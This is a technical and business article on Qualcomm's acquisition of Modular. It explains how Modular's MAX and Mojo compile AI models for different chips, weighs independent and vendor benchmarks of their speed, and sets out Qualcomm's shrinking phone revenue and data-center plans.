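The price is a more likely motive. Investors find it hard to refuse an offer at more than twice a recent valuation, especially when the company is competing with its own partners' in-house software. Waiting was also risky, because Nvidia, AMD or the large cloud providers could have improved their own tools enough to make Modular less necessary. The founders haven't mentioned either consideration in public, which is normal for companies announcing a sale.

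The founders' new jobs may have mattered too. Lattner had said that hardware companies build software badly, and as an executive vice president at Qualcomm he can try to change how one of them does it. Modular announced on its forum that Davis, until then its president, would be its general manager and a senior vice president.

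## How does Modular's software run one AI model on different chips?

Modular's software keeps the description of a model separate from the code that runs on a particular chip. A developer describes the model once, in Python, and compilers turn that description into a program for whichever chip is available, using kernels that suit the chip. The developer's code can stay the same when the chip changes, but only because someone else has already written the chip-specific parts.

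### From published weights to a graph

Companies that release open language models usually publish the parameters, also called weights, on the website Hugging Face. A short configuration file gives figures such as the number of layers. Separate code, usually written for PyTorch, contains the instructions for the model's arithmetic.

MAX does not run that PyTorch code, so someone first has to describe the model again with MAX's own Python library. Modular's *Model development overview* lists five pieces to write. The main one is the model graph, which defines the operations and how data flows between them. The others match the names in the published weight files to those in the graph, translate the configuration, build and run the graph, and register the model so that MAX can find it.

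Converting a model to run on MAX is often a small job, because most language models are variations on a few designs. Modular's *Model bring-up workflow* uses the example of Qwen2, which has the same structure as Llama 3 except for an added term in some layers. MAX already includes Llama 3, so the model code for Qwen2 changes only one setting. Models with a new structure take more work, and some mistakes don't produce an error message. For example, if a developer enters the wrong size for the store of earlier results that a model keeps during a conversation, the model still runs but writes nonsense. Modular has already converted hundreds of models, so many users never have to do this work.

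When the Python code runs, MAX records each operation but does no arithmetic yet. Modular's *Graph overview* explains that the values passing between operations are placeholders with a shape and a number format but no data. PyTorch normally carries out each operation as soon as it reaches it, which is convenient for research. MAX waits until it has the whole graph of operations so that its compiler can plan across many of them.

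### Joining operations so that data stays on the chip

According to *MAX's JIT Graph Compiler*, a talk by a Modular engineer (Boulala, 2025), the graph compiler starts from a set of only 135 operations. It works out the sizes of the matrices and does in advance any calculation whose inputs are already known. It then combines operations, a step called fusion, and plans which parts of memory the program can reuse.

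Boulala's example of fusion is a layer that multiplies two matrices, adds a constant to every number in the result and replaces negative numbers with zero. If the result is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 16-bit numbers, it takes up about 34 megabytes. Three separate kernels would move 168 megabytes, because the multiplication writes the matrix to main memory and the two later steps each read it and write it back. A fused kernel does the two later steps while each number is still on the chip, then writes the finished matrix once, moving 34 megabytes.

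To make this possible, the multiplication kernel accepts a small function and applies it to each number just before storing the result. The graph compiler builds that function from whatever operations come next, so the kernel's author does not have to predict them. The compiler reads only the kernel's declaration, which includes its inputs, its outputs and whether it accepts such a function. Outside developers can therefore add kernels that support fusion without rebuilding the compiler.

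According to Boulala, compilers that generate most kernels automatically cover many operations but often produce slower code, while systems built around handwritten kernels are fast but cover fewer operations. Modular relies heavily on handwritten kernels for the most demanding operations. This is a drawback on new chips, because Modular's graph compiler can connect a matrix multiplication to the steps around it but does not generate a fast matrix multiplication itself.

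### How Mojo differs from Python and CUDA C++

Developers write these kernels in Mojo, a language that looks much like Python. Python checks the type of each value while the program runs, which would be far too slow in a kernel that does billions of additions. Mojo fixes the types before the program runs, so its compiler can produce direct instructions for the chip.

Willison (2026) recalls in *Mojo🔥 is now open source!* that Modular originally meant Mojo to be a superset of Python, so that Python code would also be valid Mojo, but backed away from that goal around August 2025. Mojo is therefore not a faster way to run existing Python programs.

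CUDA C++ also has fixed types and a compiler. The biggest difference is that Nvidia's compiler produces code only for Nvidia's GPUs, while Mojo's can produce code for chips from several makers. Mojo also makes it easier to write code that adapts to the chip during compilation.

A Mojo function can take two kinds of input. Ordinary arguments, in round brackets, arrive while the program runs. Compile-time parameters, in square brackets, are values that the compiler must know in advance. (They have nothing to do with the parameters of an AI model.) This addition function is adapted from Boulala's talk:

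```mojo
def add[dtype: DType, width: Int](
    a: SIMD[dtype, width], b: SIMD[dtype, width]
) -> SIMD[dtype, width]:
    return a + b
```

Here `dtype` is the number format and `width` is how many numbers the function adds at once. The compiler makes a separate version of the function for each combination a program needs, perhaps eight numbers at a time for one chip and 64 for another, so nobody has to rewrite the function.

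Mojo code can also check which chip it is being compiled for. According to Modular, the compiler keeps only the `comptime if` branch that applies, so a source file can contain Nvidia-only instructions and still compile for an AMD GPU. A Modular employee explains in *MAX 26.1*, a thread on the company's forum, that the graph compiler passes the target chip and any known matrix sizes to the Mojo compiler. Modular finds good kernel settings beforehand by testing kernels on real hardware.

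C++ can do much of this with templates, which are code patterns that the compiler fills in. Modular argues that such systems can be limiting and hard to use, whereas Mojo's compile-time code is mostly ordinary Mojo. This argument is about convenience, since an expert could write a kernel with an adjustable tile size in either language.

### What MLIR adds

Most compilers translate code through intermediate forms, as Nvidia's does with PTX. LLVM, Lattner's earlier project, offers a single form close to machine code, while MLIR lets compiler writers define as many forms as they need. Lattner, Amini and colleagues built MLIR at Google because machine learning frameworks had accumulated many compilers and graph tools with no common foundation, which made it difficult to support new hardware (*MLIR*, 2020).

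Each form in MLIR is a "dialect" with its own operations and types. One program can mix dialects, so part of it can be at the level of "multiply these matrices" while another part is close to chip instructions. The compiler translates the program toward chip instructions in small steps and discards structural information only when it no longer needs it. Once a compiler has broken a matrix multiplication into individual multiplications and additions, it is hard to recognize the original operation and send it to a chip's matrix unit. Lattner and colleagues call attempts to recover lost structure "fragile".

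Modular uses MLIR for both graphs and kernels. A Mojo kernel first becomes code in an MLIR dialect, with its compile-time parameters still unset, and the graph compiler reads the kernel's declaration in this form. The Mojo compiler then sets the parameters for the chip and the model and passes the result to LLVM, which generates the chip's instructions. MAX does this when it loads a model, and it stores the results so that later starts are faster.

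MLIR is a kit for building compilers, and companies build different ones with it, so using MLIR does not by itself make code portable. According to the paper on MLIR, this freedom could lead to incompatible dialects. Qualcomm used MLIR to build an open-source compiler for its Hexagon NPUs, which it described in *Hexagon-MLIR* (2026) four months before it agreed to buy Modular. That compiler accepts PyTorch models and kernels written in Triton, a competitor to Modular's Mojo language. Modular's compiler accepts MAX graphs and Mojo kernels, so programs written for one compiler don't automatically work with the other.

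### Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices

Matrix multiplication shows why kernels need these adjustments. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, because each of the 4,096² numbers in the result requires 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. With 16-bit numbers, the two input matrices occupy only 67 megabytes, but a kernel that fetched both numbers from memory for every multiplication would move about 275 gigabytes.

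Using tiles of side T cuts this traffic to 275/T gigabytes. To compute one tile of the result, the kernel loads a tile from each input matrix, multiplies the pair, adds the product to a running total and moves on to the next pair.

| Tile side | Input loaded | On-chip space for one pair | Tiles in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.3 GB | 16 KB | 4,096 |
| 128 | 2.1 GB | 64 KB | 1,024 |
| 256 | 1.1 GB | 256 KB | 256 |

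Doubling a tile's side length halves the traffic but takes four times the space. Many kernels also load the next pair of tiles while working on the current pair, which doubles the space needed.

The best tile size depends on the chip's speed as well as its memory. A chip that loads 1 terabyte a second and does 100 trillion operations a second would take 1.4 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Loading would take 4.3 milliseconds with the smallest tiles, 2.1 with the middle size and 1.1 with the largest. If the chip can load and calculate at the same time, only the largest tiles keep its arithmetic units busy. A chip with half the arithmetic speed would need 2.7 milliseconds for the calculation, so the middle size, with sides of 128, would be large enough. Real chips often have caches that avoid some of the loading, so their figures differ, but the software still has to choose a tile size.

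Large tiles can also leave parts of a chip idle. With tiles of side 256, the result has 256 tiles. A chip with 100 cores, each working on one tile at a time, would need three rounds, and 44 cores would be idle in the last one.

In Mojo, the programmer can leave the tile size as a compile-time parameter. This sketch uses invented names for the helper functions:

```mojo
def result_tile[T: Int](a: Matrix, b: Matrix, c: Matrix, row: Int, col: Int):
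    var total = zeros[T, T]()
    for k in range(4096 // T):
        var a_tile = load_on_chip[T, T](a, row, k)
        var b_tile = load_on_chip[T, T](b, k, col)
        total.add_product(a_tile, b_tile)
    store(c, total, row, col)

comptime T = 128 if on_chip_kilobytes() >= 64 else 64
```

The last line sets the size during compilation, so the finished program contains only the version for its chip. The number of times the loop runs is also fixed at that point, so the compiler can simplify the code.

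An adjustable tile size helps only when chips need the same basic method. Modular's *Optimize custom ops for GPUs with Mojo* presents seven versions of a matrix multiplication kernel. The sixth runs 36 times as fast as the first on the same Nvidia GPU, mostly because of changes to the code, such as the order in which threads read memory, rather than a different tile size. The seventh uses Nvidia's matrix units and has yet another structure. Modular (2025) also describes a kernel for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs that keeps its results in a special memory on those chips, so changing the tile size would not make it work well on a Qualcomm NPU.

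### Serving the answers

MAX also contains the server that handles users' requests. The server converts a user's text into tokens, runs the compiled model to produce new tokens, and converts those into text.

The server combines requests because reading the model's parameters from memory is slow, and the chip has to read nearly all of them to produce even one token. If 32 users are waiting, the chip can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user. MAX uses "continuous batching", which lets new requests join the batch as others finish, so a short answer doesn't wait for a long one.

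MAX also manages the KV cache, which stores earlier results so the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every token. It divides the cache into small blocks so that it can allocate space as conversations grow. Applications send requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so developers can often switch by changing little more than an address and a model name.

A diagram in *The Modular Platform* (Dakkak, 2026), by Modular's chief scientist, shows Modular Cloud as the top layer, above MAX and Mojo. Customers pay per token for shared models or reserve machines to run their own. A customer who only sends requests has no code that depends on the chip. This is also true of other companies' hosted models, so portability here mainly helps the provider, which can move the work to cheaper chips.

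### What "without rewriting" covers

Qualcomm's June claim that models run "without re-writes for each accelerator" is reasonable for developers who write no code below the model graph, if the chip has a suitable kernel for every operation in the graph. If a kernel is missing, MAX may not run the model at all. The Modular employee in the *MAX 26.1* thread wrote that an unsupported matrix multiplication causes a compilation error unless someone has explicitly supplied a fallback.

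| Part | What happens when the chip changes |
|---|---|
| Application that sends requests | No change |
| Model code in Python | Usually no change, once the kernels exist |
| Serving software | Little or no change |
| Graph compiler | Mostly reused |
| Simple kernels, such as addition | Compiled again |
| Demanding kernels, such as matrix multiplication | New versions, written and tuned for the chip |
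| Mojo compiler | Needs a way to produce the chip's instructions |
| Connection to the chip's driver | New code |

Modular can therefore reduce the industry's duplicated work but not eliminate it. If six chip makers each needed 1,000 kernels and could share 900 of them, they would write 1,500 in total (900 shared kernels plus 100 special ones for each company) instead of 6,000. These numbers are only an illustration, and labor would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of kernels because the special ones are the hardest to write.

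### Adding a Qualcomm data-center accelerator

The first NPU that Modular's software supported was Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra, a data-center card with four chips. *Modular and Qualcomm: Same code, new silicon* (Reyes, Handa and colleagues, 2026) gives the engineers' account of adding that support. Each chip has 32 gigabytes of memory and 16 cores, and each core has separate units for vectors and matrices. The chip has no GPU-style unified memory, so the software has to move data into the small on-chip memory explicitly.

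The compiler toolkit LLVM could already produce instructions for Qualcomm's Hexagon processors, so the engineers connected Mojo to it. They added ways for Mojo programs to use the matrix unit and control data movements, and linked MAX to the software that starts kernels on the card. Qualcomm's software required a kernel's inputs in a different arrangement from Mojo's, so the engineers wrote the conversion in Mojo.

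Even adding two lists works differently on this card. The handwritten Mojo kernel has each thread loop through a range of positions, while the CUDA version gives each thread a single position. For many simple operations, Modular avoids writing both versions by separating the calculation, such as `a + b`, from the schedule that divides it among threads or cores. The graph compiler can then combine that calculation with a schedule for either chip.

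That approach was not enough for matrix multiplication and attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. Engineers wrote kernels for these operations specifically for the card, partly because its matrix unit requires data in a special arrangement and the conversion takes time. When the model produces one token for one user, each matrix multiplies only a single vector, and the conversion takes more time than the matrix unit saves. The engineers wrote another kernel for this case that uses the vector unit.

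Adding speculative decoding changed the balance. In this technique, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. With three guesses, the large model handles four positions at once instead of one, which is enough work to justify using the matrix unit. Developers using MAX never see this choice, but it required someone to measure the alternatives and write both kernels.

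The engineers began with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Its first run was about 1.6 times slower than Qualcomm's existing PyTorch version, and they needed roughly three weeks of tuning to make it faster than that version. The original description of GPT-2 could run on the new chip, but to get the best speed, the engineers also made a variant of the model with operations fused for the card.

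The engineers then moved to the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. Its weights need about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits, too much for one of the card's chips, so they split each layer across all four chips. The chips have to combine partial results in every layer, and Qualcomm's communication software sends these results through the host computer, which adds delay. The engineers checked that the model's answers matched those of a reference version, then served it through MAX without changing the model's description or the server.

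Reyes and colleagues say that Gemma 4 took "under six months" from the first work on its kernels to a live service. Elsewhere they say that the team went from a working Mojo compiler to Gemma 4 in less than a quarter. Both could be true if the real figure was under three months, but neither includes the earlier work on the compiler. Qualcomm's engineers also worked closely with the team, sharing details of the hardware and fixing problems in its software, so another company might have needed longer.

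Some evidence suggests that outsiders can do this work. Modular reports that a few engineers at HTEC, a technology services company, added support for Google's TPUs in a few months, with Modular assisting. Modular also says that its recent additions took less than a tenth of the usual engineering effort, but it doesn't give the hours worked or identify a project for comparison.

Qualcomm's next accelerator, the AI200, should need less new work because the two designs are related. By August 2026, Mojo could compile for it and GPT-2 ran on it. The engineers still had to tune the software for its larger memory, faster matrix units and additional number formats. Outside developers can study MAX's code for Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips as a model for their own. As of October, Modular had not published the code for Qualcomm's accelerators, but it had promised to do so "in the coming months".

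### Adding a phone NPU

The NPU in a Qualcomm phone chip also belongs to the Hexagon family, so engineers could probably reuse Mojo's connection to LLVM and some of the vector code. They would need to write a new connection to the phone's driver and retest every demanding kernel under the phone's memory and power limits.

Qualcomm (2026) announced a phone NPU in September with 50% more shared memory than its predecessor, a new unit for language models and support for number formats from 16 bits down to 2. With the extra memory, the best tile sizes could differ even from those for Qualcomm's previous phone chip. Kernels would need versions for the smaller formats, and the new unit would help only if Modular's compiler or kernels used it.

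Qualcomm did similar work when it adapted XNNPACK, an existing kernel library, to the Hexagon NPU. Qualcomm (2026) describes how XNNPACK rearranges weights into a convenient order, chooses between kernels with different tile sizes and number formats, and uses fused operations where they exist. Engineers could also write such code in Mojo, but they would still have to make the same choices for the chip.

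The layers above the kernels would also need changes. MAX's server is good at combining requests from many users, but a phone usually serves only one. Compiling a model when an app starts could waste time and battery, so a phone version would probably compile most of the model beforehand and ship the result with the app. Developers might keep the same description of the model, but they would probably choose a smaller model than they would in a data center.

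## How fast is Modular's software, and on which chips?

Mojo code often runs about as fast on Nvidia and AMD GPUs as code written with each maker's own tools. In some independent tests of scientific programs, however, it ran at less than half that speed, and in a few at less than a hundredth. Nearly all the published speeds for AI models come from Modular itself.

### Supported chips

*Packages*, Modular's installation guide for version 26.5 (August 2026), lists the GPUs that Modular has tested for serving models separately from those it knows to work for development. The table also includes accelerators that Modular has announced but not listed there.

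| Maker | Tested for serving | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B200 | H100, H200, A100, B300, RTX cards from the 20 series on, Jetson boards and others, for development |
| AMD | MI300X, MI325X, MI355X | MI250X and many Radeon GPUs, for development |
| Apple | none | GPUs in M1 to M5 chips, for some models |
| Qualcomm | none | Cloud AI 100 Ultra runs Gemma 4; AI200 runs GPT-2 |
| Amazon | none | Trainium, announced August 2026 |
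| Google | none | TPUs, announced August 2026 |

The B200 is the only Nvidia GPU in the tested group, so companies that own the older and very common H100 get a weaker assurance. Modular's staff have manually run four model families on Apple's GPUs, but its nightly automatic tests don't yet cover those chips. Modular also supports ordinary CPUs, including most PC and server processors made since about 2013.

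Modular's platform began supporting Qualcomm's accelerators on August 18, 2026, three weeks after the deal closed. In May, Dakkak had named only CPUs and the GPUs of Nvidia and AMD as hardware for serving models. It is not entirely clear whether the Qualcomm support counts as production use. Reyes and colleagues wrote in August that their software for the Cloud AI 100 was "serving tokens in Modular cloud today", but Modular wrote on the same day that it would bring the Qualcomm, Amazon and Google chips into production "over the coming months". The Qualcomm service was most likely a limited trial. NAND Research described the hardware-neutral layer as established "at least on paper".

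Modular does not list the NPU of any phone or laptop as supported. ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Modular Open-Sourced at ModCon 2026* (2026) mentions Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, but only as part of Modular's vision. Most Snapdragon laptops run Windows, where Mojo works only through a Linux layer, according to Modular's *System requirements*. Modular is working with Microsoft on a native Windows version. According to Plushcap's *Modular Blog*, Modular released two more versions of its platform in September and October, so support for some chips may have changed.

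### The Oak Ridge tests

The most detailed independent test comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center. For their paper *Mojo*, Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues (2025) wrote four scientific kernels in Mojo and ran the same code on an Nvidia H100 and an AMD MI300A. They compared it with versions in CUDA and in HIP, AMD's similar system for programming its GPUs. They collected at least 100 runs and did no extra tuning for either chip.

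Two of the kernels spend most of their time moving data. The seven-point stencil, used to simulate how heat or chemicals spread, updates each cell of a three-dimensional grid from its own value and those of its six neighbors. Mojo matched HIP on the AMD GPU. On the H100, it reached 82% of CUDA's speed with 32-bit numbers and 87% with 64-bit. Godoy and colleagues attribute the gap to register use. Registers are the small, fast storage that each thread uses for its current values. In the 64-bit test, Mojo's compiler used 24 registers per thread and Nvidia's used 21.

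BabelStream times five simple operations on long lists, here of 33.5 million numbers each. Mojo matched HIP on all five. On the H100, it was 1% or 2% faster than CUDA on four of them, but reached only 78% of CUDA's speed on the dot product, which multiplies two lists position by position and adds up the results. The CUDA code sets its block size to suit the Nvidia GPU, whereas the Mojo code used a compromise between the CUDA and HIP versions. Mojo allows a separate branch for Nvidia's GPUs, which might close the gap, but somebody would have to write and maintain it.

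The other two kernels depend more on arithmetic, and Mojo did worse on them. The first, miniBUDE, estimates how strongly two molecules bind, which is useful for drug discovery. Mojo reached 82% and 59% of CUDA's speed in two configurations, and 38% of HIP's speed in both. CUDA and HIP have a "fast-math" option, which speeds up calculations by letting the compiler reorder or approximate them, at the risk of small errors. Mojo had no such option at the time. This explains much of the gap on the H100, where Mojo was mostly faster than CUDA without fast-math but slower than CUDA with it. It cannot explain the whole gap on the AMD GPU, where HIP was faster than Mojo even without fast-math.

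The last kernel, Hartree–Fock, comes from quantum chemistry. Its threads often need to add to the same number in memory, so they use atomic operations, which stop two threads from changing a number at once. On the H100, Mojo took 187 milliseconds with 256 helium atoms and CUDA took 472 milliseconds. With 1,024 atoms, Mojo took 147 seconds and CUDA took 2.7 seconds. On the AMD GPU, Mojo took 25 seconds with 256 atoms and HIP took 0.18 seconds. Godoy and colleagues could not explain these differences, but they suspected that on AMD's GPU they had hit an unusual case that Mojo handled badly.

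Modular may have fixed some of these problems since the tests, which took place within months of Mojo gaining AMD support and about a year before Mojo 1.0. The tests leave out matrix multiplication and attention, which take up most of a language model's running time. The results for the data-moving kernels are still relevant to inference, because memory speed usually limits how fast a model generates text one token at a time for a few users.

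*Mojo* (2026), a later paper on financial software, reports that the Mojo language performs within 10% to 20% of hand-tuned C++ or CUDA. This adds little evidence, because the chart behind the comparison draws on published benchmarks, including Modular's own. The paper also reports that Mojo runs thousands of times faster than plain Python, but that is the wrong baseline for AI work because PyTorch already runs its arithmetic in compiled kernels.

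### A measure of performance portability

A simple way to measure performance portability is to divide the speed of the portable code on each chip by the speed of the best native code for that chip, and then take the average over all the chips:

P = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Here eᵢ is the share of native speed on chip i, and n is the number of chips. Code that reaches 90% of native speed on one chip and 50% on another scores 0.7. A chip that cannot run the code counts as zero.

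Godoy and colleagues use almost the same formula but let a share exceed 1 when Mojo beats the native code. Hartree–Fock then scores 0.92, because Mojo's faster-than-native runs on the H100 offset its very slow runs on the MI300A. Godoy and colleagues warn that this figure can mislead. The table caps every share at 1, which removes most of this distortion, and averages the runs on each chip before averaging the two chips.

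| Kernel | H100, share of CUDA | MI300A, share of HIP | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point stencil | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| BabelStream | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| miniBUDE | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Hartree–Fock | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

Even a capped average overstates the efficiency of code that performs unevenly across GPUs. If a laboratory gave each GPU an amount of miniBUDE work that native code would finish in one hour, Mojo would need 1.4 hours on the H100 and 2.6 hours on the MI300A, a total of 4 GPU-hours instead of 2. Its overall efficiency would be 0.49, not the capped average of 0.54. For Hartree–Fock, the same calculation gives less than 0.02.

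The score also depends on which chips are in the average. If the laboratory added a third chip that Mojo did not support, the stencil's score would fall from 0.92 to about 0.6. The score of a platform advertised as covering CPUs, GPUs, NPUs and ASICs therefore means little without results from all four.

Other portable tools lose speed too. *High-Performance Portable GPU Primitives for Arbitrary Types and Operators in Julia* (2026) cites one study that found penalties of 5% to 30% and another that found portable code two to three times slower than CUDA. Mojo's losses of 0% to 22% on the two data-moving kernels compare well with those results. Its miniBUDE result on AMD's GPU is about as bad as the second study's finding.

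### Modular's own figures for AI models

No comparable independent test of MAX seems to exist, so the figures for AI models come from Modular. When it added support for AMD's MI300 and MI325 series in June 2025, Modular reported throughput (tokens per second across all users) up to 53% higher than other open-source software for requests with long inputs, and up to 32% higher for those with long outputs. The models tested included Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Mistral, in the 16-bit format BF16. These are best-case figures, so the typical advantage was smaller.

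Two other claims compare MAX and vLLM on different chips. Modular reported that MAX on AMD's MI325X had higher throughput than vLLM on Nvidia's H200 for ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. In September 2025, Modular said that in early tests, MAX on AMD's MI355X could even beat vLLM on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Such results can help a buyer choose between whole systems, but they are poor evidence about software. The MI325X has more and faster memory than the H200, so MAX could have higher throughput even if it used its chip less efficiently than vLLM used the H200.

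The reported lead is smaller on Nvidia's GPUs. Modular reported in *Day Zero Launch* (spring 2026) that MAX had 15% more throughput than vLLM when running Gemma 4 on a B200. The company has published scripts that let outsiders repeat its earlier B200 tests.

According to Modular's May 2026 release notes, *MAX v26.3*, one of the company's matrix multiplication kernels was also faster than the equivalent in FlashInfer, a library of inference kernels. This held for every size tested for the model Kimi K2.5 on a B200, in Nvidia's 4-bit format NVFP4. Users would see a smaller gain, because the kernel accounts for only part of the running time. If a kernel takes 30% of the running time and becomes 20% faster, the whole model speeds up by about 5%.

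The two results for Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra both come from Reyes and colleagues. GPT-2 eventually ran at 6.7 times the speed of Qualcomm's PyTorch version. Gemma 4, a far more realistic test, ran "on par" with the existing software for the chip. The GPT-2 gain was probably so large because nobody had tuned the PyTorch version much, since few customers would buy a data-center card to run such a small model. Matching the existing software on Gemma 4 is respectable for a new platform, but a customer already running that model on this card would gain portability and no speed.

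Modular also says its cloud service has ranked at or near the top for speed on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to competing hosts, and that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found much the same. These rankings have the advantage of reflecting real traffic, but they don't measure the effect of the software alone, because a host can also rank higher by using newer GPUs or putting fewer users on each one.

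### Why these comparisons can mislead

Increasing a server's throughput often increases the delay for each user. A server that produces 1,000 tokens a second for 100 users gives each user 10 a second, while one that produces 800 for 20 users gives each user 40. The first is cheaper to run and the second feels faster, so a seller can choose whichever measure favors its product.

Which program is faster can also depend on the load. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) compares vLLM 0.19.1 with Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM 1.2.1, both at default settings, on an Nvidia L40S running an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in an 8-bit format. With one request at a time, TensorRT-LLM had 35% higher throughput. Its lead shrank to 10% with ten requests at once, and with 100 requests vLLM was 19% ahead. At 50 requests, vLLM had slightly higher throughput, but TensorRT-LLM had shorter delays in 7 of 12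 tests. Each figure rests on single measurements, so the small gaps may be noise, but the reversal is large. The ratio between the two programs' throughput changed by a factor of 1.6, far more than the 15% that Modular reports for Gemma 4.

Which program is fastest also depends on the GPU, even among chips from one maker. In *Bench360* (2025), the open-source server SGLang was the fastest of four programs on Nvidia's L4 and A10, while vLLM was the fastest on the A30. On the L4, SGLang's lead over vLLM grew from 6% with 16 requests in a batch to 20% with 32. Neither this study nor the one on regulated AI tested MAX, but there is no reason to think MAX would be an exception.

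In a speed comparison, the slower program's settings matter as much as the faster one's. Engineers who have spent weeks tuning their own software for a model may run a rival's with its default settings, and part of the difference then comes from the tuning. In the Oak Ridge tests, switching off a single setting, fast-math, made CUDA slower than Mojo in most of the miniBUDE runs on the H100.

Results also go out of date quickly. GPT-2 on the Cloud AI 100 became more than ten times faster in about three weeks of work. According to Modular's *MAX v26.5*, that release alone made Nvidia's Nemotron-H model generate tokens 41% to 81% faster on Apple's M5. Modular released a new version every six to ten weeks between September 2025 and June 2026, according to the dates in its *MAX releases*. Its rivals also improve, so a 15% lead over one version of vLLM may disappear with the next.

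A server's own timings can be wrong. Until version 26.5, MAX's server reported the delay before the first token without counting the time it spent reading the request and loading its images. Modular warned users that the reported delay would rise after the fix, although the software had not become slower. Timing both programs from the user's side avoids this kind of error. Throughput figures also usually leave out startup time, which can be long. Version 26.5 cut the time to compile and load one small vision model from 614 seconds to 428, or just over seven minutes.

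### Testing the announcement's claims

In June, Qualcomm said that Modular's platform runs models with "industry-leading performance" on CPUs, GPUs, NPUs and custom ASICs, without a rewrite for each type of chip. There is good evidence of portability across GPUs. Researchers at Oak Ridge, who had no stake in the result, ran the same kernels on Nvidia and AMD hardware.

The evidence for speed on GPUs is mixed. Mojo's portable code can match native code on kernels that mainly move data, but it does not always do so on arithmetic-heavy ones. The claim that MAX leads the industry in serving AI models on GPUs rests on Modular's figures, which are plausible but cover selected models and conditions. A convincing test would run current versions of MAX, vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM on the same GPU at several levels of load, with each tuned by people who know it well.

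Qualcomm's claim went beyond the evidence available at the time for the other kinds of chip. Modular did not announce support for any NPU until August, when it reported that its software beat the existing software with the small GPT-2 but only matched it with Gemma 4. Modular published no speeds for Trainium or TPUs when it announced support for them, and the tests described here did not compare MAX with rival software on CPUs.

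Qualcomm also said the deal would improve performance per watt, but none of these tests measured power. Faster software on the same chip usually does more work for each unit of energy, but a busier chip also draws more power, so a 15% gain in speed may bring a smaller gain in efficiency. Qualcomm could show whether MAX improves efficiency by publishing the energy used per token with its old software and with MAX on the same card.

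The promise of "optimal day-zero performance" on new Qualcomm hardware is about the future. Modular has offered new models on the day of their release, but on GPUs it already supported. Supporting a new chip is harder, and in August the AI200 could run only GPT-2. A fair test would measure a current model's speed on a new Qualcomm accelerator on the day the chip goes on sale and again six months later. A sharp increase would mean the software was not ready on day zero.

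## Why did Qualcomm want Modular?

Qualcomm's phone business was shrinking when it bought Modular, and the company hoped to make up the lost revenue with other products, especially chips for data centers. The most convincing of the several reasons it gave for the purchase is that its new accelerators would need good software as soon as they shipped.

### A shrinking phone business

Phone chips brought in $5.1 billion of Qualcomm's $8.5 billion in chip revenue in the quarter to June 28, 2026. Phone chip revenue was almost the same in the following quarter, but 26% lower than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026).

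One cause was a memory shortage. AI data centers were buying so much memory that prices soared for everyone, including phone makers. Some phone makers cut production and used up chips they already had, and others chose cheaper or older Qualcomm chips to offset the cost of memory. On the July earnings call, finance chief Akash Palkhiwala said that the phone market would shrink by a low-teens percentage and that Qualcomm's revenue from Android phones would fall by about 20%, according to LSEG's transcript.

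The other main cause was Apple, which had long bought modems from Qualcomm to connect its phones to the mobile network. Apple now makes its own modems for some phones, and Qualcomm expects it to rely mainly on those. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated on the July call that Apple accounted for about $7.5 billion of Qualcomm's fiscal 2026 revenue, and Palkhiwala called this a fair estimate. That equals nearly a third of the year's phone chip revenue. Memory prices may fall again, but the Apple revenue is unlikely to return.

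The pretax margin of Qualcomm's chip business also fell, to 24% in the September quarter from 29% a year earlier, according to *Qualcomm's (NASDAQ: QCOM) Chip Margins Crater* (Prior, 2026). Suppliers had raised their prices for making and testing chips, and Qualcomm's own price increases were taking effect only gradually.

Qualcomm's response is to sell more outside the phone market. Non-handset revenue grew 24% in fiscal 2026 to about $13.1 billion, and Qualcomm (2026) expects it to grow by more than 60% in fiscal 2027. Growth of 60% would add about $7.9 billion, slightly more than Qualcomm's revenue from Apple in 2026.

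At its investor day on June 24, Qualcomm raised its fiscal 2029 target for non-handset revenue from $22 billion to $40 billion. The new target includes $10 billion from cars, more than $14 billion from IoT devices and more than $15 billion from data centers. The old one included no data center revenue. To reach $40 billion, non-handset revenue would have to grow about 45% a year for three years. Qualcomm expects phones to provide about a third of its chip revenue by then, or roughly $20 billion. Phones brought in more than that in fiscal 2026, so Qualcomm is not assuming that its phone business will recover fully.

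### Four kinds of data-center chip

Qualcomm plans to sell four kinds of data-center product, and Modular's software matters much more to some than to others. The dates in the table come from Qualcomm's investor-day slides, and the last column is an estimate based on what each product does.

| Product | Revenue starts to grow | Customers named | Need for Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity chips | Fiscal 2026 | Amazon | None |
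| Custom chips | October–December 2026 | Amazon | Small |
| AI accelerators (AI200, AI250, AI300) | Second half of fiscal 2027 | Humain, Microsoft | Large |
| CPUs (C1000) | Second half of fiscal 2028 | Meta | Moderate |

Qualcomm's accelerators are general products that it has to persuade many customers to adopt, and those customers will expect their models to run on them. Custom chips also run AI models, but a company large enough to order its own design usually has its own software team. CPUs run ordinary programs built with ordinary compilers. Connectivity chips carry data between other chips and machines, so they do not run AI models.

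Qualcomm plans a new accelerator each year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm unveils AI200 and AI250 AI inference accelerators*, when Qualcomm introduced the first two, it said the AI200 would arrive in 2026 and the AI250 would follow a year later with more than ten times the effective memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory). The AI250 is due in mid-2027 and will be the first to put the processor underneath a stack of memory, a design Qualcomm calls high-bandwidth compute.

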